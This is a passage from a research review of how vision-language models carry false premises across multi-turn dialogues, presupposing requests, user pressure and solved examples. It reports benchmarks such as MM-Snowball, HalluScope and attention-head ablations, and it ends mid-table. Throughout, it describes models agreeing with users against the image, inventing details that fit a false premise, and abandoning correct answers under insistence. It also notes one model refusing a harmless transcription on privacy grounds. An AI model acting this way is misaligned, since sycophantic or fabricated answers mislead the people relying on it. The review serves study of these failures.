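A model that rejects a premise once may not reject it again. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in 50.95% of dialogues at turn 3 but in only 10.60% at turn 5, so in at least 40% of all dialogues it was right at turn 3 and wrong at turn 5. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the corresponding minimum is about 48%.

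GPT-5, by contrast, was slightly more accurate at turn 5 than at turn 3, so its answers show no growth in error over the turns designed to produce snowballing. Jiang and colleagues also report that GPT-5 answered turns 3, 4 and 5 all correctly in 23.25% of dialogues, and Kimi K2.5 in 36.95%. Subtracting these figures from each model's accuracy at turn 5 gives the share of dialogues in which it answered turn 5 correctly after an error at turn 3 or 4, which is about 26% for GPT-5 and about 28% for Kimi K2.5. An error at turn 3 or 4 therefore often did not lead to another at turn 5.

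How to interpret these sequences depends on which replies the conversation history presented as the model's own. The dataset contains both a correct and a false reply for each turn, but Jiang and colleagues do not state whether the test used these prepared replies or the tested model's actual ones. If it used the actual replies, a model that rejected the premise at turn 3 had a useful correction in its history at turn 4, so small differences at turn 3 could grow into large ones. If every model was given the same false replies, the later scores measure how well each model resisted errors attributed to it.

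### The missing comparison without a history

The basic test of carryover would be to ask each model the turn 5 question with no earlier turns. Jiang and colleagues report no such condition, and none in which all the earlier turns are true. When they removed turn 1 or turn 2 from the dialogues, the pattern of decline and recovery moved earlier but kept its shape. This result, which they describe without giving figures, is evidence that the exact position of the false premise does not matter. It cannot show how much of the decline comes from the history, because the false premise and the questions about it remain.

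The omission matters because the question at turn 5 can itself contain the false content. A question such as "Since it is red, what does that imply?" could mislead a model even as the first question in a conversation. Turn 4 tests the history more directly because its pronoun has no clear meaning without the earlier turns. Asking the turn 4 question without a history would require naming the object, which would again introduce the false premise.

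Jiang and colleagues tested a method, developed by Zhong and colleagues, that blends the model's usual predictions with predictions made from the image and the current question alone. On MMHalSnowball, where the questions are mostly neutral and the history contains the falsehood, the method raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 14.96% to 32.84%. On turns 3 to 5 of MM-Snowball, it changed the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B by less than half a percentage point. This may be because the current question supplied much of the false content, which remains when the history is removed. The result is only indirect evidence for that explanation, because the method may have given too little weight to the predictions made without the history, and those predictions are of little help when the question refers to something only as "it".

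MM-Snowball therefore shows large differences in how models handle a conversation that keeps returning to a false premise. It doesn't show what share of the errors at turn 5 came from earlier turns, so its decline can't be compared directly with the decline that Zhong and colleagues measured in MMHalSnowball, using the same questions in both conditions.

### What the recovery at turn 6 establishes

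Accuracy rose for all eleven models when the user told them to look again. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 10.60% to 74.40%, and GPT-5 from 49.35% to 77.80%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the false history suppresses the visual evidence without erasing it.

The recovery does show that the models can still answer some questions about the image after a long misleading conversation. This is unsurprising, since the visual tokens remain in the sequence. It is uncertain whether the models still use those tokens when they answer, and turn 6 tests this.

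But the instruction to look again is not the only difference between turn 5 and turn 6. Nine of the eleven models scored higher at turn 6 than at turn 1, when they had no misleading history, so the question at turn 6 was probably easier, unless the instruction improves accuracy even in a fresh conversation. Either way, the rise from turn 5 to turn 6 overstates how much the false history had suppressed the models' visual ability. A model could also take the request to look again as a hint that something in the conversation was wrong, and withdraw its earlier claim without taking any new information from the image.

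Zhong and colleagues kept the question the same and, after the false description, added an instruction to answer based on the given image. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell slightly, from 14.96% to 13.41%, and two other open-source models did not improve. At turn 6 of MM-Snowball, the same version's accuracy rose from 0.50% to 33.10%. The instructions were worded differently, but the contrast suggests that changing the question contributed much of the recovery, at least for this older model.

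A stronger test would repeat the same question from turn 5 with and without the instruction to look again. It would also give that instruction after a history of true statements, to see how often models withdraw correct ones. If accuracy rose after false histories and stayed high after true ones, the models would be using the image and not merely reacting to the doubt implied by the instruction. Until someone runs that comparison, suppression is a plausible explanation of the recovery, but the size of the effect is unknown.

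### False statements by the user and by the model

A model might accept a user's false statement because training has made it agreeable, and might repeat its own false statement to remain consistent. The four benchmarks introduce the falsehood in different places, so their results are hard to compare on this point.

| Study | Where the false content appears | Who wrote it | Same question tested without the history |
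|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | The model's earlier reply | ChatGPT | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | The model's earlier reply, when that reply is false | The tested model, in response to supplied questions | Yes |
| Cao and colleagues | The model's earlier replies, and the user's questions at turns 3 and 4 | The tested model and the benchmark | Yes, for turn 5 |
| Jiang and colleagues | The user's questions from turn 3, and possibly the model's replies | The benchmark; authorship of the replies not stated | No |

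None of these studies compares the same false sentence in the user's turn and in the model's turn with everything else held constant, so they can't show which speaker misleads a model more. Jiang and colleagues describe acceptance of the premise at turn 3 as sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, and attribute the later errors to a tendency toward consistency. Their scores fit this account, but the user's questions still assume the false premise at turns 4 and 5, so agreement with the user could also explain those errors.

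It also matters whether a model made the error itself or was given it in a prepared reply. A prepared falsehood can contradict something the model recognizes easily. A model's own errors are more likely when the image is difficult, so the visual evidence against them is often weak. Zhong and colleagues' preliminary experiment partly addressed this by counting only questions that the models answered correctly when asked without the earlier conversation. The results suggest that models do follow their own errors, but the experiment covered only three models from 2023.

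The false statement can also come from another model. *Visual Multi-Agent System* describes systems in which several vision-language models work in turn and pass on visual information largely as text. An error by one model can then grow as later models rely on its description. Adding a second model to check the first would help little if the second relied mostly on the first model's description of the image.

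The newest models in MM-Snowball were released before mid-2026, and a brief search found no snowballing results for models released since then. The paired-image test by Zhu and colleagues includes some models newer than those in the 2024 benchmarks, but the earlier answer in that test is about a different version of the picture, and the test doesn't insert a false statement about the current one.

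## Requests that presuppose something the image does not show

A request can contain a false assumption about an image even when no prompts or examples come before it. For example, "Describe the four waterlilies in the image" takes for granted that the image shows four waterlilies. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition.

Describing a fourth flower is an error because the request is about the image. A model might repeat the user's number only as a label, without confirming it, as people sometimes do. But the answers in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, by Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, often add details that fit the user's number. Asked about three pairs of leggings, Qwen2-VL described a light pink pair, a white pair with a small pattern and a plain white pair. In another answer, it described 52 wine glasses in a grid of 13 rows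 and 4 columns. When the researchers switched off a few of its attention heads, the model described two pairs of leggings and two glasses.

### Counting under a false number

Rudman and colleagues tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each (LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro) on CountBench, a set of 491 captioned images for measuring how well models count. They first asked each model how many objects there were and kept only the images it counted correctly. They then asked it to describe $N+k$ objects in the image, where $N$ is the true number and $k$ runs from 1 to 5. A program took the first number in the answer that was not negated. If that number was $N+k$, the answer counted as a prompt-induced hallucination.

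With two to four objects in the image, the models usually gave the true number. They accepted the false number in the request in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. Above four objects, the size of the error no longer mattered much, and agreement with the false number approached 80% to 90%. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. LLaVA-OneVision was more resistant than the others and corrected some requests that were off by 10, 20 or 50. Its average agreement with the false number was 42.58% across all counts, so its agreement was probably well below 80% for many of them.

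The models were also less sure of larger counts. Under the neutral question, they gave the true number a high probability for up to four objects. From five upward, they gave more probability to neighbouring numbers, even though the test included only images that the model had counted correctly. Lower confidence was correlated with more copying (0.37 for Qwen2-VL, 0.46 for Janus-Pro and 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision). A linear relationship would therefore account for about 14%, 21% and 1% of the variation, respectively. Some of the correlation may come from the number of objects itself, since crowded pictures are likely to be harder in several ways.

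The high rates above four objects may partly reflect unreliable counting. On images with seven objects, the three models counted correctly only 48% to 56% of the time, so some of the correct answers that passed the filter may have been lucky or weakly held, and therefore easy for the false number to change. The results for two to four objects are better evidence that wording can override what a model perceives clearly, but this happens less often at those counts.

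### The heads that pass on the number

To find out which components carry the false number into the answer, Rudman and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output at every position with its average over the whole sequence. If $H_t$ is the head's output at position $t$ and the sequence has $T$ tokens, then every $H_t$ becomes

$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

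A head that is switched off still contributes a signal of typical size, but the signal is the same everywhere, so it carries no information about any particular word. The researchers scored each head by how often switching it off changed the answer from the false number to the true one. Switching off the highest-scoring head corrected 48.99% of these answers in LLaVA-OneVision, 38.90% in Qwen2-VL and 31.18% in Janus-Pro.

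They then switched off the highest-ranked heads together. Switching off ten worked best for LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro. For Qwen2-VL, switching off three corrected 67.14% of the answers, but switching off ten corrected only 3.43%, probably because it disrupted the model's ability to write an answer at all. The table shows the results for the chosen sets and for equal numbers of heads picked at random from the same layers. All figures are percentages of answers to the misleading requests.

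| Model | False number, all heads on | False number, random heads off | False number, chosen heads off | True number, all heads on | True number, chosen heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.58 | 37.80 | 1.42 | 45.68 | 77.80 |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.51 | 54.60 | 3.22 | 37.70 | 70.66 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.10 | 58.30 | 10.19 | 30.54 | 70.90 |

Accuracy on the neutral counting question rose by 4.35 points for LLaVA-OneVision and changed by less than a point for the other two models, so all three could still count. Removing random heads had little effect, so the large one came from removing these particular heads.

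The researchers chose the heads for their effect on counting, so a colour task gives a more independent test. It used requests such as "Describe the purple banana" for a picture of a yellow one. With the same heads, copying of the false colour fell from 99.04% to 4.79% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 79.73% to 20.28% in Qwen2-VL and from 85.22% to 44.58% in Janus-Pro. An answer that mentions no colour also counts as a success on this measure, so the share that gave the correct colour was lower, at about 79%, 70% and 45%. The heads clearly affect more than counting, although in Janus-Pro they account for only about half of the colour copying.

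Many of the heads are in the language model's earliest layers. Seven of the top ten in LLaVA-OneVision and five of the top ten in Qwen2-VL are in the first layer, while three of Janus-Pro's top ten are in the first two. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share five of their top ten heads, including the two highest-ranked. These two models have different vision encoders but the same language model, Qwen2, while Janus-Pro uses a different language model. The overlap is good evidence that the mechanism comes largely from the language model and remains after that model is trained to handle images, though this evidence comes from only one pair of models.

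How the heads produce the error is less clear. The top head in LLaVA-OneVision attends mostly to nearby text, as expected of a head that helps copy a word. The top head in Janus-Pro attends almost entirely to image tokens, which doesn't fit that explanation as well. Switching off heads in the first layer might also stop the model from reading the number in the request properly, leaving it with only the image to count from. With the heads off, the models could still repeat a sentence on command in 96% to 100% of cases, which suggests they could still read the request, but that sentence contained no number. A better test would be a question that requires reading a number, such as whether the picture shows more than four flowers.

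### What this implies for larger models

Rudman and colleagues caution that the heads they found may not generalise to much larger models. A larger model has different heads, so the search would have to be repeated. The behaviour also occurs in large models. In the six-turn dialogues of MM-Snowball, even GPT-5 failed to reject more than half of the false premises at the turn that introduced them.

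Evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, found that larger models within a family resisted false claims better. After four rounds of persuasion, InternVL-3 kept 25.9% of its correct answers at 1 billion parameters and 50.1% at 8 billion. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, tested models on blank images and measured how often they internally registered that the image was missing but answered as if they could see it. This rate rose from 25.5% to 40.1% between the 7-billion and 72-billion versions of Qwen2.5-VL, but was close to zero in the newer Qwen3-VL. The two tests are very different, but training seems to matter at least as much as size.

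### Presupposed objects

A number is only one thing that a request can presuppose. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a benchmark called HalluScope to compare false presuppositions with two other causes of error, poor vision and learned expectations about which objects appear together. They used two sets of 3,000 photographs and asked four questions about each picture. One example is a baseball scene in which nobody wears a cap:

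- Does the image contain a baseball bat? (The bat is there.)
- Is a statue present? (The statue is absent and unrelated to the scene.)
- Does the image contain a baseball cap? (The cap is absent but would fit the scene.)
- What logo appears on the batter's baseball cap? (The question presupposes the absent cap.)

The researchers calculated which objects tend to occur together across the photographs. They then chose the plausible object by taking the one most strongly associated with the scene among those their detection software could not find there. For the last question, a language model judged whether the answer rejected the false presupposition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one of the two sets.

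| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | Presupposed absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |

The last two columns cover the same objects in the same photographs, so comparing them comes close to the basic test for carryover. In 54.6% of pictures, LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered that the plausible object was absent, but it rejected the presupposition in only 6.3%. So in at least 48.3% of pictures, it answered correctly when asked directly but accepted a question that assumed the object was there. The minimum for Qwen2.5-VL is 16.7%.

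Part of that gap may come from the form of the question. A model can answer a yes-or-no question with a simple "no", but a question about a logo requires it to object to the question itself. HalluScope also has no question that presupposes the unrelated object, such as what colour the statue is. Its results therefore can't separate the effect of the presupposition from the effect of combining it with an object that the model already treats as fairly likely to be present.

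Training can largely change this behaviour, which is further evidence that poor vision isn't the main cause. Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 to prefer answers that matched the image, and the rate at which it rejected false presuppositions rose from 5.85% to 83.54% across the two sets. But on a separate benchmark, its accuracy on questions with true presuppositions fell from 100% to 75.54%, so the trained model sometimes rejected true presuppositions too.

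### The tone of a request

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, asked whether more forceful wording makes models invent more. They generated 600 images in which the detail in question was missing or unreadable, such as a badge with a blurred name or a clock without hands. Because nothing in these images could supply an answer, any specific name or time was false. They asked three open models, MiniCPM-V 2.6, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, about each image at five levels of pressure:

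1. Ask whether the name is clearly visible, yes or no.
2. Ask the model to please attempt to transcribe it.
3. Tell the model to transcribe it accurately.
4. Tell the model that it is required to provide the transcription.
5. Tell the model to provide the name immediately, without refusal or explanation.

The rate of invented answers rose sharply from level 1 to level 2 in all three models. It later fell from level 2 to 3 in Qwen3-VL, from level 3 to 4 in Qwen2-VL, and at level 5 in MiniCPM-V.

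The jump from level 1 to level 2 is weak evidence about the effect of tone, because the task changes as well. The question at level 1 is whether the name is readable, while the prompts from level 2 up presuppose that there is something to transcribe. The increase fits the HalluScope results better than it fits an effect of politeness or force.

Hong and colleagues suggest that strongly worded demands can trigger refusals that developers trained into models for safety. This may explain MiniCPM-V's results at level 5, where the model declined in one reply to give the name on a badge because doing so might "compromise privacy and security". It avoided inventing a name without recognising that it couldn't read one. The explanation fits the Qwen models less well, because their rates first fell at levels with no hostile language. At level 3, the word "accurately" might have encouraged caution.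 Because the experiment used only one template for each level, it can't separate the effect of tone from that of wording.

The invented details also come from a different source than the fourth waterlily. The request implies that there is a time to read but doesn't say what it is. One model read a clock as 10:10 and mentioned that watch advertisements often show that time. The request pushed the model to give a time, and the model probably got 10:10 from its training.

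### Copying and deference

A model may repeat a false number simply because it is in the context (copying) or because the user appears to believe it (deference). Researchers call it visual sycophancy when a model agrees with the user against the image, though some also use the term for any confident answer without visual support. *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for visual sycophancy, covering ten visual tasks, and found that models agreed with users while ignoring what the images showed.

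In the counting experiment, the requests always gave the number as a digit. Janus-Pro's answers contained a digit 43.95% of the time, and nearly all of those answers were wrong, while its correct answers almost always spelled the number out. Janus-Pro therefore appears to have copied the digit token itself from the request. LLaVA-OneVision usually spelled out even its wrong numbers, so it repeated the false quantity as a word.

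In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) found that plainly stating a wrong answer misled models more often than appealing to the user's authority, which would be unexpected if deference were the main cause. They tested five newer reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-Mini, using only questions that each model had answered correctly without pressure. When the false claim came with the question, models adopted the wrong answer in 57.91% of cases on average after a plain statement, 45.11% after a claim of authority and 39.78% after an appeal to what other people think. The plain statement remained the most effective when the researchers paraphrased each kind of pressure.

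Deference to status is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but this doesn't establish copying, because a bare statement from a user can sound like information or an instruction, whereas "I believe" admits that the user might be wrong. To separate deference from copying, an experiment would have to put the same false sentence in the user's message and in a neutral source, such as an old caption.

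Islam and colleagues also looked for where the models' written reasoning first shifted toward the user's belief. The shift mostly began with a changed reading of the image on clock faces, and with an acknowledgment of the user's belief on questions about social stereotypes. Graders agreed less about how a shift began than about whether one occurred, so this is only tentative evidence that both processes occur.

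Small details of wording can reverse the effect. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models were told that one side of a picture was slightly larger and then asked which looked larger. On control images without an illusion, Sonnet named the stated side in 84% of the cases where it chose one. Haiku, without extended reasoning, chose the opposite side 69% of the time, apparently because it took "even so" in the question as a contrast. On the illusion images, the models' answers mostly followed the illusion and not the false statement, so a strong visual impression can override what the prompt says.

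Other studies have the user deny a correct answer after the model has given it. *Don't Deceive Me* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5's accuracy then fell from 63.25% to 24.71%, and InternVL2-8B's from 76.90% to 33.40%. Reasoning models are also affected. In *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (2025), three of them lost between 25.6 and 28.8 points on average. For video, *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) found a drop of 46.07 points for Qwen3-VL on a benchmark designed for this test. These figures count any loss of accuracy, whatever its cause. When a denial doesn't suggest a replacement, the model has no false content to copy, so deference or uncertainty is a better explanation for a new wrong answer than carryover.

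### Repeating a false claim

People often repeat themselves when a model disagrees, and repetition might strengthen the effect of a false claim. Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of this on images. They chose 920 multiple-choice questions that all eleven of their models answered correctly, then had a simulated user argue for a wrong option for up to four rounds. In separate runs, the user relied on insistence, logical argument, claimed expertise or emotional language. Once a model gave in, the researchers ended that question and counted it as wrong, so accuracy could not rise in later rounds.

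The first message caused most of the drop in accuracy, from 100% to 51.7% averaged over all models and styles. The researchers call the insistent style "repetition", but even its first message restates the claim, for example by adding that the answer is undeniable. This style was surprisingly effective against strong models. GPT-4o kept 26.4% of its correct answers after one insistent message, compared with about 80% or more after each of the other three styles. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 62.3%, compared with over 90% after the other styles. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models trained heavily to follow instructions may treat insistence as an instruction.

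A second insistent message lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly further, to 25.8% and 62.0%, but LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell from 75.0% to 51.4%. Repetition may therefore affect some models more than others, but the second message was also worded differently, made the conversation longer and gave the model another chance to change its answer.

To control for these differences, the researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o on three versions of the conversation. The first had false claims in every round, the second had a false claim only in the first round and neutral text after that, and the third had only neutral text. With only neutral text, accuracy stayed close to 100%, so length and repeated questioning had little effect by themselves.

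The main results also limit how much of the accuracy loss repetition could explain in these two models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy fell from 64.4% after the first round to 56.6% after the fourth, and GPT-4o's fell from 69.9% to 66.5%. Because the repeated and single-claim versions are the same in the first round, repetition can account for at most 7.8 points of the loss in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 3.4 points in GPT-4o, unless accuracy recovers when the user stops repeating the claim. The first message alone lowered their accuracy by 35.6 and 30.1 points, respectively.

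Studies that call their tests "multi-turn" do not always repeat the false claim. In Islam and colleagues' version, the model answers the question and then receives a single message disputing its answer. Compared with putting the false claim in the original question, this raised the average rate of agreement from 40.07% to 51.23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but lowered it from 36.87% to 10.78% for Grok 4.2. The comparison shows how models respond to a challenge after they have answered, not the effect of repeating a claim.

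Results from longer dialogues are mixed. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* summarises studies in which many models in medical conversations gave in at the first objections, and others in which pressure that adapted to the model's replies kept producing more failures over many turns. Adaptive pressure combines repetition with new arguments, so it can't isolate the effect of repetition.

Repeating a claim to a model that has just rejected it also signals that the user is dissatisfied. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), a text-only experiment, avoids this by placing the same statement several times in a simulated social media feed and later asking the model to rate how true it is. The effects it reports differ between models. Researchers could test repetition with images by placing a false caption in the context once or several times, keeping the total length the same, and then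 asking a neutral question. None of the image experiments described here does this, and none repeats a presupposing request such as "describe the four waterlilies" over several turns.

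## Solved examples placed in the prompt

The false statements in the previous experiments were about the current image. The answer in a demonstration, or solved example, is usually correct but is about a different image.

Users add demonstrations because a model can pick up a task from them without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a user who wants the model to count animals' legs can show it a dog with the answer "4" and a parrot with the answer "2", then show it a new animal. The examples convey what to count and how to write the answer, but they also put two numbers into the context. If the new animal has a different number of legs and the model reports one of these numbers because it appeared in an example, the error is carryover.

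### Three shortcuts

A model can get a plausible answer from the solved examples without using the current image. It can copy the last example's answer, choose the most common answer, or reuse the answer from the example whose wording is most similar to the current question. In the constructed prompt below, each shortcut leads to a different error.

| Example | Picture | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
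| 1 | A white mug | What colour is the mug? | White |
| 2 | A red bus | What colour is the bus? | Red |
| 3 | A red kite | What colour is the kite? | Red |
| 4 | A red umbrella | What colour is the umbrella? | Red |
| 5 | A blue boat | What colour is the boat? | Blue |

The current picture shows a green mug, and the question is "What colour is the mug?" A model that copies the last example's answer will answer "blue", and one that gives the most common answer among the examples will answer "red". A model that copies the answer from the example with the most similar wording will answer "white", because the first example asks the same question about another mug.

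The shortcuts are harder to tell apart in practice. Many systems choose the examples that most resemble the current question and put the closest one last, so copying the last answer and matching the text can give the same result. Similarity can also affect a majority vote. Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, compared models with a simple vote in which closer examples count for more:

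$$\hat{R} = \arg\max_R \sum_{i\,:\,R_i = R} e^{S_i}$$

Here $R_i$ is the answer in example $i$, and $S_i$ measures how closely that example's picture and text resemble the current ones. Suppose the white mug example has a similarity of 2 and every other example has 0.5. White then scores $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and red scores $3e^{0.5} \approx 4.9$, so the weighted vote chooses white even though red is more common.

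A shortcut can also give the right answer. If the current mug were red, a model that always gave the most common answer in the examples would appear to have used the image. To detect shortcuts, an experimenter has to change the order, balance or wording of the examples and see whether the answer changes.

### Early evidence that the text mattered most

The first detailed studies tested models based on Flamingo, an early design for processing mixed sequences of images and text. Chen, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, gave such models randomly chosen examples and altered one part at a time. Removing the example images or replacing them with blank ones hardly changed the results, but replacing the example answers with random English words cut performance almost to zero.

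The models still depended on the current image. When the researchers removed it and kept the example images, scores fell by up to 50% on visual questions and by nearly 100% on captions. The models also don't seem to have taken much specific content from the examples. Chen and colleagues replaced the example answers with answers to the same question about a different picture, so a photograph of three books might have the answer "5". This lowered performance only slightly. The models were probably using the examples to learn what kind of answer to give.

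The Flamingo design partly explains why the example images mattered so little. A word can get visual information directly only from the last image before it, so an example image can influence the final answer only through the example's text. Models that put visual tokens in the text sequence don't have this restriction. But Chen and colleagues found similar patterns in one of them, Qwen-VL, so training probably contributes too.

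Bertini Baldassini and colleagues extended these tests to more tasks, mainly with the model IDEFICS 9B. On visual questions, removing or randomly replacing the images in 16 examples lowered the score by only 1.2 to 1.5 points, while replacing the example questions with random ones lowered it by 9.5. Images mattered much more for classification, where the text of each example is only a word or two, and the examples were almost useless without them. In captioning, example captions alone raised the score by 31 points over using no examples, and adding their images raised it by another 20. When the example captions were paired with random images, the model overused the most common words and phrases in the captioning dataset.

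The clearest evidence of shortcuts came from examples that resembled the current question. On classification, the weighted vote was about as accurate as IDEFICS with the same examples. Similar accuracy alone doesn't prove that IDEFICS was voting, since the two methods could be right about different pictures. But both became less accurate when the researchers balanced the labels in the examples, as one would expect if both relied on the most common label.

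Copying also depended on similarity. With randomly chosen examples, the model almost never repeated an example's answer exactly. With similar examples, it repeated the last example's answer on 12% of visual questions, not counting yes-or-no answers. In captioning, it repeated the last caption word for word 24% of the time with four examples and 4% with 32. When the researchers reversed the order so that the least similar example came last, the model copied the last answer less often but still favoured recent examples over the most similar ones. Some copied answers must have been right, because questions about similar pictures often have the same answer. A copied caption is more likely to contain an error, since two photographs rarely match in every detail.

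### Captions without their images

The October 2025 study *What do vision-language models see in the context?* tested seven models with up to about 9 billion parameters on image captioning. Each example was a captioned photograph similar to the current one. The researchers blacked out the example images in one test and removed them in another, leaving only the captions. With the images removed, OpenFlamingo did about as well, and the LLaVA models and one version of InstructBLIP did better. The base version of Idefics2 and another version of InstructBLIP did much worse.

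The Idefics2 result may not mean that the model used what the example images showed. Its developers trained it on documents that mix images and text, so a list of captions without images was an unfamiliar format. Black images kept the familiar format, and most models performed similarly with them. After training to follow instructions, Idefics2 handled missing images better, but its captioning score with examples was about 20 points lower than the base version's. The researchers suggest that this training made it rely less on the examples.

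The improvement in the LLaVA models could also have more than one cause. LLaVA-1.5 was trained on single images, and its score fell to zero with eight or more complete examples, so removing the extra images may have given it a prompt it could handle. The example captions could also have helped, because captions of similar photographs tend to mention the right objects. The score measures how closely a caption resembles human ones, so copying common details from the examples could raise it even if the model occasionally added an object that wasn't in the current picture.

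### Effects on invented objects

Two studies from 2024 tested whether examples affect hallucination, and they reached opposite conclusions. *MIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used POPE, which asks whether a particular object is present in an image, and placed solved POPE questions before the real one. As the number of examples increased, accuracy rose slightly for two instruction-trained models, IDEFICS-I and Idefics2-I, and fell for the others, including OpenFlamingo and the base version of IDEFICS. Liu and colleagues concluded that examples do little to reduce hallucination and may make it worse. However, their score counts missed and invented objects equally as errors, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the models invented more objects.

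Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Introspection to Best Practices*, instead asked models 500 questions that could not be answered from the image, such as what colour the writing on a spare tyre was when the picture didn't show it. The correct response was to say that the question couldn't be answered. For each question, they drew eight examples from a pool in which half the questions were answerable and half were not. The table shows how often four of the models they tested responded correctly, in percent.

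| Model | No examples | Random examples | Examples with similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo 4B | 12.0 | 76.2 | 85.6 |
| IDEFICS 9B | 0.6 | 61.4 | 74.8 |
| IDEFICS 80B | 2.0 | 59.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | 33.4 | 46.6 |

Both studies included OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS models, so the choice of models is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. But the examples demonstrated different things. A solved POPE question demonstrates how to answer yes or no, which the model can probably already do, and adds another picture whose contents the model might confuse with those of the current one. An unanswerable example demonstrates a response that the model rarely gives otherwise.

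The second test also rewards constant refusal, because all 500 questions were unanswerable and a model that always said "I don't know" would score 100%. Wang and colleagues make this criticism and note that a model can learn the phrase from the examples without using the image. Examples with similar wording may have helped partly because more of them were also unanswerable, which would have given the model more chances to copy the right response. Xu and colleagues mixed in answerable examples to discourage constant refusal, but the test didn't measure whether models also began to refuse questions they could have answered. The results show that examples can teach a model to decline, but not that they help it recognise when a question is unanswerable.

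### Balanced examples and learned expectations

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues at Princeton University published an experiment designed to rule out these shortcuts. Their main test set had 650 ordinary pictures and 510 that contradicted a learned expectation, like the three-legged peacock described earlier, across five tasks:

- counting an animal's legs
- naming an animal's colour
- naming the shape of a traffic sign
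- saying which way an object faces
- saying where one object is in relation to another

Two people labelled each picture without knowing the intended answer. The researchers kept a picture only if both gave that answer and judged the image clear, which eliminated 426 of 936 contradictory candidates.

The researchers balanced the answers in the examples as evenly as possible, so choosing the most common answer would not help. Copying the last answer would be right only by chance. In four of the five tasks the question was always the same, so its wording couldn't point to a particular example. The examples also mixed ordinary and contradictory pictures. For each task, the researchers averaged the results over ten sets of examples.

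Wang and colleagues describe the model as choosing between ways of solving a problem:

$$p(A \mid I, Q, D) = \sum_s p(A \mid I, Q, s)\, p(s \mid I, Q, D)$$

$D$ stands for the demonstrations, and each $s$ is a possible method, such as recalling how many legs the species normally has or counting the legs in the picture. In this account, the demonstrations make the model more likely to count, but they don't supply the answer or teach it how to count.

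To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that recall is always right for ordinary pictures and always wrong for contradictory ones, while counting is right 80% of the time for both. If the model uses recall 80% of the time without examples and 30% of the time with them, adding examples raises its accuracy on contradictory pictures from 16% to 56% but lowers it on ordinary pictures from 96% to 86%. The examples make the model count from the image more often, which reduces accuracy when recall would have been more reliable.

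The larger models followed this pattern. As already reported, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on contradictory pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on contradictory pictures but lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The table shows the change for each task with 16 examples, in percentage points.

| Task | 8B, contradictory | 8B, ordinary | 32B, contradictory | 32B, ordinary | 235B, contradictory | 235B, ordinary |
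|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +8.6 | 0.0 | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +6.7 | +3.3 | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape | +4.8 | +7.5 | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | −11.5 | +0.5 | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Spatial relation | −3.4 | +7.8 | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

The loss of 6 to 7 points on ordinary animals fits the explanation that the larger models relied less on prior knowledge of the species and more on imperfect counting. The 8B model became less accurate on contradictory pictures in the direction and spatial tasks, so examples don't reliably help smaller models. The direction results are also harder to interpret because every contradictory picture in that task showed an object facing up or down, while ordinary objects faced one of the other four ways. The 235B model's large gain could therefore mean that the examples made it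 more likely to answer "up" or "down", as well as making it rely more on the image.

Some small models from other families did much worse with examples. Qwen3.5 4B fell from 64.2% to 22.3% on the direction task, and from 95.0% to 23.3% when counting plain circles. The researchers suggest that prompt length may be responsible, since 16 or 32 examples with images can take up more than 100,000 tokens. Results also depended on which examples were used. Qwen3-VL 32B averaged 53.7% on counting with 16 examples, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the ten sets of examples.

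### Checking what the examples contributed

The examples might have taught the model only that the usual answer was often wrong, because they included many contradictory pictures. That alone wouldn't tell it the right answer, since ruling out one of five possible leg counts leaves four. Further leg-counting tests with Qwen3-VL 32B separate the possible effects more directly. All except the baseline used 16 examples.

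| Examples | Accuracy on leg counting |
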